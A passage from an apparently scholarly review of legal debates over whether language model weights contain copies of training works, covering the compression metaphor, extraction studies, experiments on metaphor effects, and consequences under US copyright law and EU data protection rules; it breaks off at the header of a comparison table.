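American law offers little support for treating a model as a derivative work merely because it was made from protected text. Lemley and Cooper explain that a derivative work, like a copy, must be substantially similar to the original, so an author can't use the derivative-work right to avoid proving similarity. A JPEG of a photograph passes this test because people can still recognize the photograph. If someone compressed it so heavily that nobody could tell what it showed, the file would have come from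 the photograph without being a copy of it. Likewise, a language model's weights come from its training text but probably aren't a copy of most of it.

### Is "compression" a fallacy?

Matthew Sag thinks the word "compression" misleads courts. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, he quotes the authors' side at the May 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Explaining their expert's view, it compared training to lossy compression, which it described as turning a giant file into a ZIP file and losing some of the contents. ZIP files actually lose nothing. The authors' side then argued that a model merely repeats its training data, so training could not be transformative.

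Sag accepts that "compression" is technically accurate, but says "learning" and "abstraction" would be equally accurate. He says people who hear "compression" think of MP3s and JPEGs, which they use in place of the originals without noticing a difference. Those formats also discard the same kinds of detail from every file, under rules their designers chose in advance. Memorization, by contrast, is uneven and unintended, and researchers can't reliably predict which works a model will retain. He thinks calling training compression is a way to avoid finding out how much of a particular work a model has kept.

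He is right about JPEGs, and his advice to examine each work separately is sound. But unevenness isn't a reason to reject the technical term, because compression in the technical sense is uneven too. An ideal code would store a passage that recurs often and leave out one that appears once. The technical comparison also gives a rough idea of which works to test first, since models tend to memorize famous and widely quoted books.

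Lemley and Cooper reply that Sag rejects the everyday analogy without addressing the technical claim. They argue that a memorized passage is one the model has compressed with little loss, so anyone who takes memorization seriously can't dismiss compression. They would keep such terms and explain them, as lawyers do with "fair use" and "copy", which also mean something different to the public.

This dispute is mostly about words. Sag (2026) doesn't deny that models memorize, and in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* uses the finding that Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. Lemley and Cooper grant that "compression" may mean something different to a lay reader than to an information theorist. They disagree with Sag about whether explaining the term is enough. The mistake about ZIP files suggests that lawyers can misunderstand the term even with an expert's help. Smit (2026),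 in *Metaphors we judge AI by*, likewise argues that most lawyers can approach these systems only through metaphors. But Judge Orrick dealt with the problem in *Andersen* by telling the artists to define "compressed copies", which is close to what Lemley and Cooper recommend.

Even Lemley and Cooper make a mistake in one footnote. To defend the statement that models "store" information, they cite Delétang and colleagues and say that better prediction means a more efficient representation of the data in the weights. But Delétang and colleagues showed that a model can help turn a text into a short separate file, which doesn't require the weights to hold the text. Lemley and Cooper get this right in another footnote, where they explain that a model can be a good compressor without being an archive of its training data.

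### The filing cabinet

Aline Larroyed, a researcher at Dublin City University, objects to the words "memorization" and "file". In AI lab TL;DR's *The Fallacy Of The File*, a podcast episode about her article of that name, she says that a language model is not a filing cabinet full of copyrighted material and that training is "parameter optimisation, not the storage of protected expression". Wolters Kluwer's *The city in panic over its chatty machines*, a blog post, makes a similar case. It compares a model to a wine connoisseur who can identify a vintage without storing its chemical formula in their brain. It argues that any reproduction happens when the model produces output, and that rules treating training as copying would mainly hurt universities and small companies.

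Lemley and Cooper answer that Larroyed takes the title of *The Files Are in the Computer*, a joke from the film *Zoolander*, too literally. A model can store things without being arranged like a filing system. They are right, because "parameter optimisation" can result in "storage". Training adjusts the weights to predict the text better, and if a passage appears often enough, the adjustments can store it. The connoisseur is also a poor comparison, because identifying a wine takes only enough knowledge to tell it from other wines, whereas Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a whole novel.

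The blog post also treats verbatim output as a rare result of adversarial prompting. Such output is rare for most works, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of a Harry Potter novel when researchers simply asked them to continue the text. The concern about universities is reasonable, but it is about whether training should be lawful. A court can hold that a model contains nine songs without deciding that all training is infringement.

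### Brain scans and locked files

One objection is that extracting a work from a model doesn't establish that the model contains a copy of it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction to research in which software reconstructs a recognizable version of a picture from scans of a person's brain activity, recorded while they look at it. The scans contain information about the picture, but this doesn't establish that there is a copy of it in the person's brain. The software was trained on many photographs and fills in what the scans leave out. Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction also relies on knowledge that the researchers bring. For example, Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages from the book.

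Lemley and Cooper object that brain-scan research uses two systems, a brain and a separate program that makes the pictures. In extraction, the model being tested writes the text itself. The prompt affects whether a memorized passage appears but doesn't put the passage into the weights.

Cooper and colleagues prompted the models with parts of a novel published after they were trained and could extract nothing outside the copyright notice. Prompting a model with part of a book is therefore not enough to extract the rest.

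*Sandman Slim* shows the difference within a single model. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the novel's opening sentences, it invented a different continuation. But it used the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had learned who the character was without memorizing the novel's text.

Haviv and colleagues give two other examples that are harder to answer. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as an ordinary one, but if nobody has the key, it is arguably not a copy of anything. An expert may be able to recover a deleted file from a hard drive with special tools and some knowledge of what was in it. Haviv and colleagues say that current extraction methods can't distinguish such a drive from one where the file was never deleted. They propose judging models by what could be extracted with a standard program that, like a PDF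 reader, opens any file without knowing its contents.

By that standard, some models probably contain copies. The researchers who extracted the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B supplied little more than a person does in choosing which PDF to open. The standard would exclude many weaker results, especially those that need a long extract from the book as a prompt. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain copies. They give the example of a program whose parameters are the training data, and which answers each question by looking up the most similar training example.

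They also argue that memorization is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can memorize material that copyright doesn't protect, such as a phone number, and can infringe without memorizing anything. For example, image models can draw a recognizable Super Mario in new poses that match no particular training picture. Both points are correct, and Cooper and Grimmelmann also make the second, using Darth Vader as their example. But Haviv and colleagues also claim that what models memorize is frequently generic or weakly protected. Lemley and Cooper respond by pointing to the novels that researchers have extracted from models. Neither side can say what share of all memorized text is protected, because testing is slow. Lemley and Cooper report that checking about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took more than a year of GPU time.

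### Microsoft Word, pi and *No Man's Sky*

Lemley and Cooper doubt that the wording of the Copyright Act can settle which models contain copies. Under the Act, a work is "fixed" when someone embodies it in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means that a pirated book isn't a copy, since the author never authorized it, but courts ignore the problem. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges will also have to consider the law's purpose, and predict that courts will ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model.

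They point out that Microsoft Word contains every letter and punctuation mark needed for the Harry Potter novels, but nobody would say that the novels are in Word, because a user has to type them. The digits of pi may well include *Hamlet* in some numerical code, but to find it a reader would need to know where it begins, and that position would probably take about as many digits to write down as the play itself. By contrast, a person can open a stored file by giving its name. The question is therefore how much of the work the user has to do.

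*No Man's Sky* is a space exploration game that generates planets as players reach them. Lemley and Cooper think a court would say that these planets aren't in the game until someone arrives. They describe the process as partly random, but the game calculates each planet from a fixed number, so every visitor finds the same landscape. A short input therefore gives a large, repeatable output, just as a file name does. Yet it seems odd to call the game a copy of its planets, because a rule produces them and there was no earlier planet to copy. A small network that has learned to add also uses a rule to produce its sums. Easy retrieval is evidence of a copy only when the output matches a particular earlier work that no general rule would produce, such as a novel.

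### Easy, impossible and in between

The test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to use divides works into three groups for each model:

- **Works that are easy to recover.** Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from a short opening, with the same result each time. A court would probably say that it contains copies of them.
- **Works that nobody can recover.** If thousands or tens of thousands of attempts produce no significant part of a book, as with *Sandman Slim*, the model probably doesn't contain a copy in any legal sense.
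- **Works that someone can recover only sometimes.** A significant part of the text may appear once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

They tentatively think that a model probably doesn't contain copies of works that appear only sometimes in its output. They picture the model as an enormous tree that branches at each token. If the one attempt in a thousand that matches a book counts as stored, the other 999 seem to count too, and a model that fits on one computer would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They prefer to say that such a model holds ingredients from which someone can make the work.

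But they also see a problem with this. The text that matches the book may have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the others has a probability of one in a hundred million, which makes the matching text 100,000 times more likely than any other.

Counting bits gives an estimate of how much of a passage comes from the user and how much from the model's weights. If a model that knows English but not the book needs about 4 bits per token, a 50-token passage takes about 200 bits. Someone who types the passage into Word supplies all of them. If a model produces the passage once in a thousand attempts, picking out the right attempt takes about 10 bits, and the other 190 come from the weights. By this measure, the passage is much closer to a stored file than to text that no one has yet typed into Word. A court could still decide that a thousand attempts are too many, but that would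 be a judgment about convenience, since nearly all of the text comes from the weights.

The groups also depend on the decoding method. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most likely continuation of a prompt, and beam search will then often return it every time, while sampling would take about a thousand attempts. The first group depends on the method too, because beam search is what makes the whole of Harry Potter easy to recover. Lemley and Cooper write that passages throughout the two novels have probabilities above 95%, but for Harry Potter this overstates the findings of the study they rely on, in which only 43.3% of the book was in passages with a probability of at least 50%.

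Better methods will move more works into the first group, as Lemley and Cooper acknowledge. A model that doesn't count as a copy of a book today might then count as one next year, even if nobody changes its weights. Cooper's 2024 essay with Grimmelmann avoids this because its definition of memorization covers methods that nobody has found yet. The essay says that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, whereas Lemley and Cooper's 2026 article predicts that courts will recognize only the copies that people can retrieve without much trouble.

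### Copies that nobody sees

Even if everyone agreed on which works people could recover from which models, they would still disagree about whether the law should care about a copy that no user ever sees. Lemley and Cooper think it shouldn't. They would prefer a rule based only on output. They suggest that Congress could remove the word "reproduced" from the definition of a copy, so that only works that reach people would count, but they fear that lobbyists would make the law worse if Congress reopened it. Judges might instead extend rulings that the few seconds of video a streaming service holds in memory are not a copy, or treat the copying of a work that is hard to extract as trivial, like showing a painting briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper concede that either approach would go beyond current law, and that weights last much longer than streaming data.

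The article discloses that Lemley formerly represented clients in the AI cases. Those clients would benefit from such a rule, but not from the article's account of current law, under which some models already contain infringing copies unless a defense such as fair use applies.

Haviv and colleagues think that under American law, infringement already depends on a model's outputs, not on what it holds internally. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with that policy but doubt that it is the law. Copyright protects even unpublished private letters, and the Copyright Act uses the same definition of "copies" for protection and for infringement.

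Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post criticizing the Munich ruling against OpenAI, proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. That would exclude text that researchers can extract only with special methods. But it might not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is a normal way to use it. Wyczik also argues that a model with a billion weights can't store entire works because it could memorize only about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. But that is enough for about 9,000 novels. His better argument is that EU law allows the incidental inclusion of a work in other material, and that memorization is incidental because developers don't want it. The Munich court rejected this argument because it held that the other material must itself be a work, but Wyczik says the directive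 contains no such condition.

Sag would also focus on outputs, but as part of fair use. He expects the results to vary by medium, since a few notes can be enough to infringe a song and a recognizable sketch can infringe a cartoon character, while infringing a novel usually takes much closer copying. A music model and a text model trained in nearly the same way could therefore face very different legal risks. He argues that companies that filter their outputs will have a stronger defense. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) argues that courts should look beyond outputs and examine whether particular training decisions substantially increased memorization. It tries this approach on Pythia, whose developers openly documented its training.

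A rule based only on outputs works best when one company runs the model and can filter what users see. It works less well for open-weight models. If Meta publishes weights from which anyone can recover a Harry Potter novel, people who download them can ignore any filter, and the author would have a claim against whoever generates the text but perhaps not against Meta. Lemley and Cooper worry that treating the weights as a copy would have the opposite result. Every download would make another copy, so a company that publishes its model could owe far more than one that keeps the same model on its own servers. They see no good reason to penalize openness in this way. That is a fair objection to the size of the damages, but a company that publishes its weights does give up control over what people extract from them.

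## Do metaphors change how people judge AI?

Scholars who argue over whether courts should use the word "compression" assume that the choice of word can affect a decision. The idea goes back at least to *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things in terms of more familiar ones, and that this affects how they think and act. If they are right, a judge who thinks of a model as an archive may be more likely to look for stored books in it than one who thinks of it as a student. But people also choose metaphors to express opinions they already hold, and a written judgment may not show whether a metaphor influenced the judge or only expressed the judge's existing view. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning people different metaphors and comparing their judgments.

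### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether metaphors change people's judgments are about crime. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes one in which 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. One version called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or jails, and social reform, such as better schools. Enforcement was the main proposal of 74% of the students who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students named the figures as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and only 15 named the metaphor.

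Four online experiments followed. In one, the two reports differed by a single word, and 71% of people who read "beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". In another, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The two groups' proposals did not differ, so having the word in mind was not enough to change them.

When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the "beast" readers and 22% of the "virus" readers chose to look further into policing or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, it had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. They also reported that the choice of metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans and other participants differed by 8 or 9 points.

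### Smaller effects, or none

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), a second series of experiments, found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments based on that design, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. These added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", because a difference between "beast" and "virus" readers doesn't show which group's answers the metaphor changed.

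Participants ranked five policies for dealing with crime, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 when the text called crime a "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The other three experiments, with about 250 people each, also found no effect of the metaphor, though they were too small to rule out a slight one. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before they read the text, the average rose after reading from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read.

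The original researchers replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement. But in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked people to rate the policies from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and neighborhood watches scored 37, down from 59 a few years earlier. When they counted this policy as reform, people who had read about crime as a "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to put an enforcement policy first than people who had read about it as a "virus". This was true both in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues and in a new one with 526 people.

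That result is fragile, because the combined data showed the opposite effect under the old classification. A further experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two choices, more street patrols or school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the "beast" readers and 53.4% of the "virus" readers, a difference that would arise about 4% of the time if the metaphor had no effect. Patrols were also chosen by 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats, so the gap between the parties was nearly three times the gap between the metaphors, the reverse of the 2011 finding. A metaphor therefore probably moves opinion on crime by a few points at most.

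These results may not carry over to AI. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that a metaphor influences people only when they need it to understand the subject. Most people already have some idea of what crime is, but far fewer know what training does to a network's weights, so a metaphor might have more influence on how they judge AI.

### Toddlers, brains and copy machines

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) varied the metaphor for an AI system in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first study, 140 Americans planned a vacation with what they believed was a chatbot. The replies came from five customer-service workers, who didn't know how the researchers had described the chatbot to each person. Some participants had read that the chatbot was modeled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others after a "shrewd travel executive" or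 a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group got no description.

People who had read a description comparing the bot to a toddler or a teenager expected it to be less usable, rating it 2.41 out of 5 in advance, against 3.10 for those who had read a comparison to an executive or a professional. After the conversation, the toddler and teenager groups rated it higher, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using it, averaging 4.25 against 3.42. The workers operating the bot had served everyone in the same way, so people seem to have judged it against their expectations. A later study found that people who had not yet tried the system were more drawn to it when the description suggested competence.

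The study by Khadpe and colleagues is good evidence that a metaphor can change how people judge AI, though not always in the direction the metaphor suggests. A metaphor could similarly work against a lawyer who calls a model an archive of books if the model then fails to produce a single page in a demonstration. But Khadpe and colleagues varied how skilled and friendly the bot sounded, which is a different question from whether a model has learned from a book or copied it.

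For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped most of the answers into 20 categories. The most common were tool and brain, at about 10% each, followed by search engine at 9%. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, described AI as a thief.

None of the 20 headings is compression. One participant compared AI to a copy machine, but the blurry JPEG does not seem to have become a common public description of AI, at least by 2024. The answers do include the broader contrast between storing and learning, with search engines and libraries on one side and brains and children on the other. Each pair accounts for about 14% of answers. The match is rough, since many people who mentioned a search engine were thinking of a program that looks things up online. Over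 the period, comparisons with search engines and computers became less common, while comparisons with assistants, teachers and friends became more common.

Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, race and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and scores for how warm, competent and human they made AI sound, raised this to 21%. But people chose their own metaphors, so the researchers can't tell whether thinking of AI as a thief makes people distrust it or whether people who already distrust AI choose that metaphor.

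None of the studies cited here tests how the compression comparison affects judges, jurors or the public, or whether its effect differs from that of the comparison with learning. Claims that the word "compression" or "learning" has misled courts are therefore based on reading what lawyers and judges have written.

### Reading the judgments

Michiel Smit's *Metaphors we judge AI by* is the most detailed reading of this kind. Smit, a legal scholar at Leiden University, examines judgments, court filings and company statements, mainly from Europe and the United States. He asks how metaphors affect disputes over whether companies may train on protected works, whether models contain copies of them, and whether copyright protects what AI produces.

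Smit finds that AI companies and their defenders describe models in two ways. One breaks the model down into numbers, so that no book seems to be in it. The other describes it as a brain that learns, knows and memorizes. OpenAI, for example, told the U.S. Copyright Office that its models are much like a person who has read a book and put it down. Their opponents talk about copying and storing, which Smit argues is often the better description of memorization.

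The brain metaphor also supports an argument that Smit calls a "reverse reductio": if a model infringes copyright by memorizing a poem, then so does a person who learns it by heart, which is absurd. He objects that people do not store texts as models do, and that a company can't publish and sell a brain.

Smit concludes that the best explanation for conflicting judgments is whether the judge accepts, perhaps unconsciously, the dominant metaphor. His main example is the split between Judge Alsup, who compared training to teaching schoolchildren, and Judge Chhabria, who rejected the comparison.

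The two judges disagreed about whether competition from AI-written books matters, as Smit's explanation predicts. But they agreed that training was highly transformative, even though Chhabria denied that a model learns from a book as a person does, so a judge can reach that conclusion without the metaphor. Alsup may also have decided first that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new works, and then used the comparison to schoolchildren to illustrate the point. Smit acknowledges in a footnote that Alsup may have thought human and machine learning only similar enough for the law to treat them alike, and criticizes him for not explaining this. Alsup's opinion is consistent with all of these possibilities.

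In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected a picture that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, reasoning that people who use AI are still creating with a tool, as photographers do with a camera. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to protect images made with Midjourney because it did not regard the program as a tool that the user controlled. Both countries require a human author, so Smit attributes the different results to the tool metaphor. But the Copyright Office also reasoned that users can't predict what Midjourney will produce, a factual point that doesn't depend on the metaphor.

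Smit's analysis can show which metaphors judges use and how their arguments depend on them, but not what the same judges would have decided without them. Smit examines the brain metaphor closely but says little about compression, and he uses the phrase "compressed copies" himself without asking what it might lead a reader to assume.

### Each side picks its own metaphor

Lawyers choose metaphors that help their clients. Those representing authors usually compare a model to a compressed copy, while those representing AI companies usually compare it to a student. A judge who sides with the company for some other reason may still repeat the student comparison from its brief, so favorable metaphors and favorable rulings would tend to appear together even if the metaphors had no influence. The crime experiments avoided this problem by assigning the metaphor at random, which researchers can't do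 in a real lawsuit.

A metaphor doesn't always help the side that uses it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued compared training Claude to training a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid the use of their books in training. Judge Alsup used the comparison against them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, law professors supporting the authors made the same comparison. They argued that people have always learned from books, and that learning has never been enough to make copying fair use. If training is the same as learning, they reasoned, it has no new purpose and should not count as transformative.

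So the comparison with learning can support either side, depending on what a judge already thinks the law allows learners to do. The blurry JPEG comparison is just as flexible, as Chiang's and Reisner's articles show. The metaphor alone is not enough to predict a ruling.

### What a test would look like

An experiment could give everyone the same facts about one model and one novel and vary only the description. One group would read that the model learned from the novel, another that it keeps a compressed copy, and a third that training adjusted the model's weights to predict the text. The third group would be the control, like the group that read the "problem" version in the experiments by Steen and colleagues.

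The researchers should also vary the evidence. They could tell half of each group that the model reproduced nearly the whole novel from a short opening, and the other half that thousands of attempts recovered almost none of it. They could then compare the effect of the wording with the effect of the facts. If the word "compressed" shifted opinion by five points and the extraction result shifted it by fifty, Sag's worry that the word misleads courts would look much less serious.

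Participants should answer separate questions about whether the text is in the weights, whether someone could extract it, whether the weights are legally a copy, and whether the company should pay. A metaphor might affect one answer without affecting the others. Given the dispute over how to classify neighborhood watches, researchers should decide beforehand what each answer counts as and check those classifications with a separate group of people at about the same time.

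A fourth group could read about a compressed copy and a short definition of compression that mentions that models retain some texts better than others. If the definition removed most of the word's effect, that would support Lemley and Cooper, who want to keep the word and explain it.

The number of people needed depends on how large an effect researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the first one in the crime experiments (74% against 56%), they would need about 105 people in each group. For the later gap of 61.0% against 53.4%, they would need about 660 in each. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public online, but probably not that many judges. Law students or practicing lawyers could stand in for judges, though they have less practice in discounting what advocates say.

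Judges also hear from both sides, while each participant in the crime experiments read only one metaphor. An experiment closer to a lawsuit would give some people two opposing briefs, each with its own metaphor, and give others the same briefs in neutral language. It should also vary the order of the briefs, because in the 2011 experiments a metaphor had an effect at the start of the crime report but not at the end. In a real case, the plaintiff's complaint usually comes first.

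## What follows for regulators if a model contains copies?

If a judge or official decides, for whatever reason, that a model contains a work, the decision affects who besides the developer can be liable, in which countries the copyright owner can sue, and what a court can order. Data protection authorities face a similar question, because a model's weights may hold personal information, such as a name with a home address, as well as passages of a novel.

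### Every download as a copy

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce a Harry Potter novel. If a court held that the model's weights are a copy of the novel, a hospital that downloaded the model to summarize patients' notes would also have copied the novel, even if nobody there ever prompted the model for its text. Lemley and Cooper reach this result from the Copyright Act, whose definition of a copy covers an object from which people could reproduce a work, whether or not anyone does. The model wouldn't need to contain the whole book, since copying any protected part that is more than trivial can infringe.

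OpenAI and Anthropic also duplicate the proprietary models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but they don't release those weights. Lemley and Cooper therefore think a company that publishes its weights could owe more. American law limits this effect in one respect, because statutory damages are set per work, so a million downloads of a model containing one novel wouldn't multiply them. An owner who registered the work in time can ask for these damages, which usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The downloads would matter more if the owner asked for the developer's profits instead, or sued the people who had downloaded the model.

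If the weights are not a copy, downloading them does not infringe copyright. Copyright owners then have to rely on the copies that developers make to assemble training data and on the model's output. In the United States, an owner generally has three years to sue over an infringement, and a developer might copy its training data only once, so the deadline could pass while the model is still in use. If the weights are a copy, each new duplicate is a separate infringement with its own three-year limit.

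Copyright owners can realistically base a claim on a chatbot's outputs when a company runs it. The law professor Philipp Hacker argues in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that the provider is responsible for protected text in an answer because its system produced the text. Advocate General Szpunar takes a similar view in his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. But when somebody runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the obvious defendant is that person, whom the owner will probably never find.

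Developers and their supporters reply that a copy nobody sees does an author no harm. In *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), the law professor Edward Lee similarly proposes that plaintiffs should have to prove that a model memorized a specific work by showing an infringing output. He says most of the lawsuits against AI companies don't allege such an output. His rule would stop claims over books that nobody can recover from the model. But it would also help a company that only filters its outputs, and it would exclude good evidence, such as the probabilities an expert can calculate from the weights.

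Even a copyright owner who proved that the weights are a copy could still lose on fair use. Lemley and Cooper think that most fair use arguments for training apply equally to a memorized passage that only influences how the model writes other things. The one difference they see is that the model is a commercial product and the training dataset usually isn't. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) considers whether memorization could rule out fair use for the technology as a whole, and stresses that every generative model memorizes something. A rule that any memorization defeats fair use would therefore make all of them unlawful, including models that retain only a few pages of protected text.

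### Models trained in another country

Copyright law generally covers only what people do inside a country's borders, so a developer can train its model wherever the law is most favorable. The claim that a model contains copies gives copyright owners in other countries something to sue over. In Munich, GEMA could use this claim against Suno, which had trained its model in the United States but kept the weights on German servers.

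A company that runs its own model can move it out of Germany and still serve German users, leaving German copyright owners with claims only about the songs those users receive. Moving the model doesn't help a company that publishes its weights, because its German users download the copies onto computers in Germany. Treating models as containing copies therefore affects open-weight models most, since each download makes another copy, possibly in another country.

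Some rules apply to training done abroad whether or not the model's weights contain copies. If Getty wins its appeal in London, offering a model in Britain could infringe copyright because of how the developer made it abroad. Szpunar discusses whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the Union in the part of his opinion that he considers hypothetical, and he treats this question separately from the status of the finished model.

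The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by regulating access to the market. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Clifford Chance, *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers*, 2025). According to one of the Act's recitals, this applies wherever the training took place. A regulator can therefore ask an American or Chinese developer how it respects opt-outs without first showing that the model contains anyone's work.

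### Withdrawal, destruction and payment

An American court that finds infringement can forbid further copying and order infringing copies destroyed. Lemley told The Atlantic that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a book or only "a set of instructions" for making a copy on request. If judges decide that it contains the book, a company might have to retrain its model from scratch on licensed material.

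Classifying the weights as instructions rather than copies might not prevent a destruction order. The Copyright Act's section on destruction also covers "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced", which it lists alongside plates, molds and master tapes. A model that reproduces a novel fits that description fairly well, even if it isn't itself a copy.

Judges can refuse to order a model destroyed, and Lemley and Cooper think fairness gives them good reasons to. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized some novels, but destroying it would also end its many uses unrelated to those novels. The Munich order against Suno is narrower, since it covers only six works. But it forbids storing them as parameters, so Suno couldn't comply in Germany just by filtering what users hear.

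To pay the owners of copied works, a company would have to know whose works its model contains. Lemley and Cooper say that nobody can test every model on every work in its training data. They also cite law professor Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book adds so little to a model's value that negotiating thousands of licenses would cost more than the licenses are worth. That argument is weaker for large publishers and news agencies, which control many works and can license them all in one contract.

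Hacker proposes changes to EU law that avoid the question of what is in the weights. Legislators could require developers to get permission before commercial training, or require it only for some kinds of AI, such as entertainment. He prefers a payment scheme, such as a levy that developers would pay to collecting societies. Payments would depend on things anyone can check, such as the type of output or whether the product is on sale. The scheme would pay authors whose books a model learned from but did not memorize. It would pay nothing extra to the few whose books the model can reproduce, unless it took memorization into account.

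The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the Court of Justice to be cautious in *Like Company v Google*. It warned that a rash decision could leave Europe with AI that mostly non-European multinationals sell as a service under license, without solving the problem of paying creators fairly. Rightholders can answer that the present position also favors large companies, which already use their work without paying. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright* reports that, in the same case, Like Company argued that training had systematically reproduced its content and that Gemini's answers replaced visits to its websites. Neither complaint requires the finished model to contain the articles, but Google still denied that Gemini stores content.

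### The Hamburg view: a model holds no personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. People have the right to access the data an organization holds about them, to have it corrected and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. If a model's weights contain personal data, those rights may apply to the weights.

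In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that these models don't store personal data. A model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes the fragments M, ia, Mü and ller. According to the paper, the model keeps only numbers that reflect how such fragments tend to combine, and these are linguistic patterns, not information about anyone called Mia Müller.

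The authority says that tokens and the relationships between them do not point to a particular person, unlike internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. It acknowledges that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense, because an output may match the training data by coincidence, and a successful attack takes expertise, money and access to the training data. It adds that getting around a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

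The argument about fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers for separate letters, none of which refers to her. The question is whether someone can recover the combination. If a model gives nearly every token of her address a very high probability after her name, it holds the address in the same sense that Llama 3.1 70B holds the Harry Potter novel. The authority is right that nobody could reconstruct the whole training set, but one address may still be recoverable.

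The argument about effort is stronger, since a stranger who gets an address from a chatbot can't easily tell whether it's real. But Mia Müller can check it without the training data, because she knows where she lives. The paper is probably right about most people, though, because someone whose details appeared once among trillions of tokens may have left almost no trace in the weights.

The Danish authority took a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with both authorities and argues that a model that has memorized personal data could itself be personal data. Unlike a table of average incomes, a model can sometimes return one person's details.

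### The European board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at Ireland's request. The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that authorities must examine each one. It reasoned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original but may still allow someone to recover it.

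A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could use it to obtain the data of any person in its training set. This covers extracting the data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time, and getting it by asking the model questions, whether deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available.

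A model that protected nearly everyone's data but readily gave out one person's telephone number would fail this test. The developer has to provide evidence that its model passes, and the board warns that testing against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Authorities may expect more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use, since the public can try many more attacks.

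The board also wants developers to document the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. This ratio gives a rough idea of how much a model could store but, as with Llama and novels, it can't rule out that the model contains a particular person's details.

The board doesn't mention compression, but its test depends on whether a model stores its training data, which it treats as a question of evidence. Its threshold is also lower than the one Lemley and Cooper expect from American courts, which they think would look for easy extraction. The same weights could therefore count as containing personal data in Europe without counting as a copy of anything in the United States.

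The two positions lead to different results when a developer has trained a model unlawfully or when someone asks for erasure:

| Situation | Hamburg paper | EDPB, if the model isn't anonymous |
|---|---|---|
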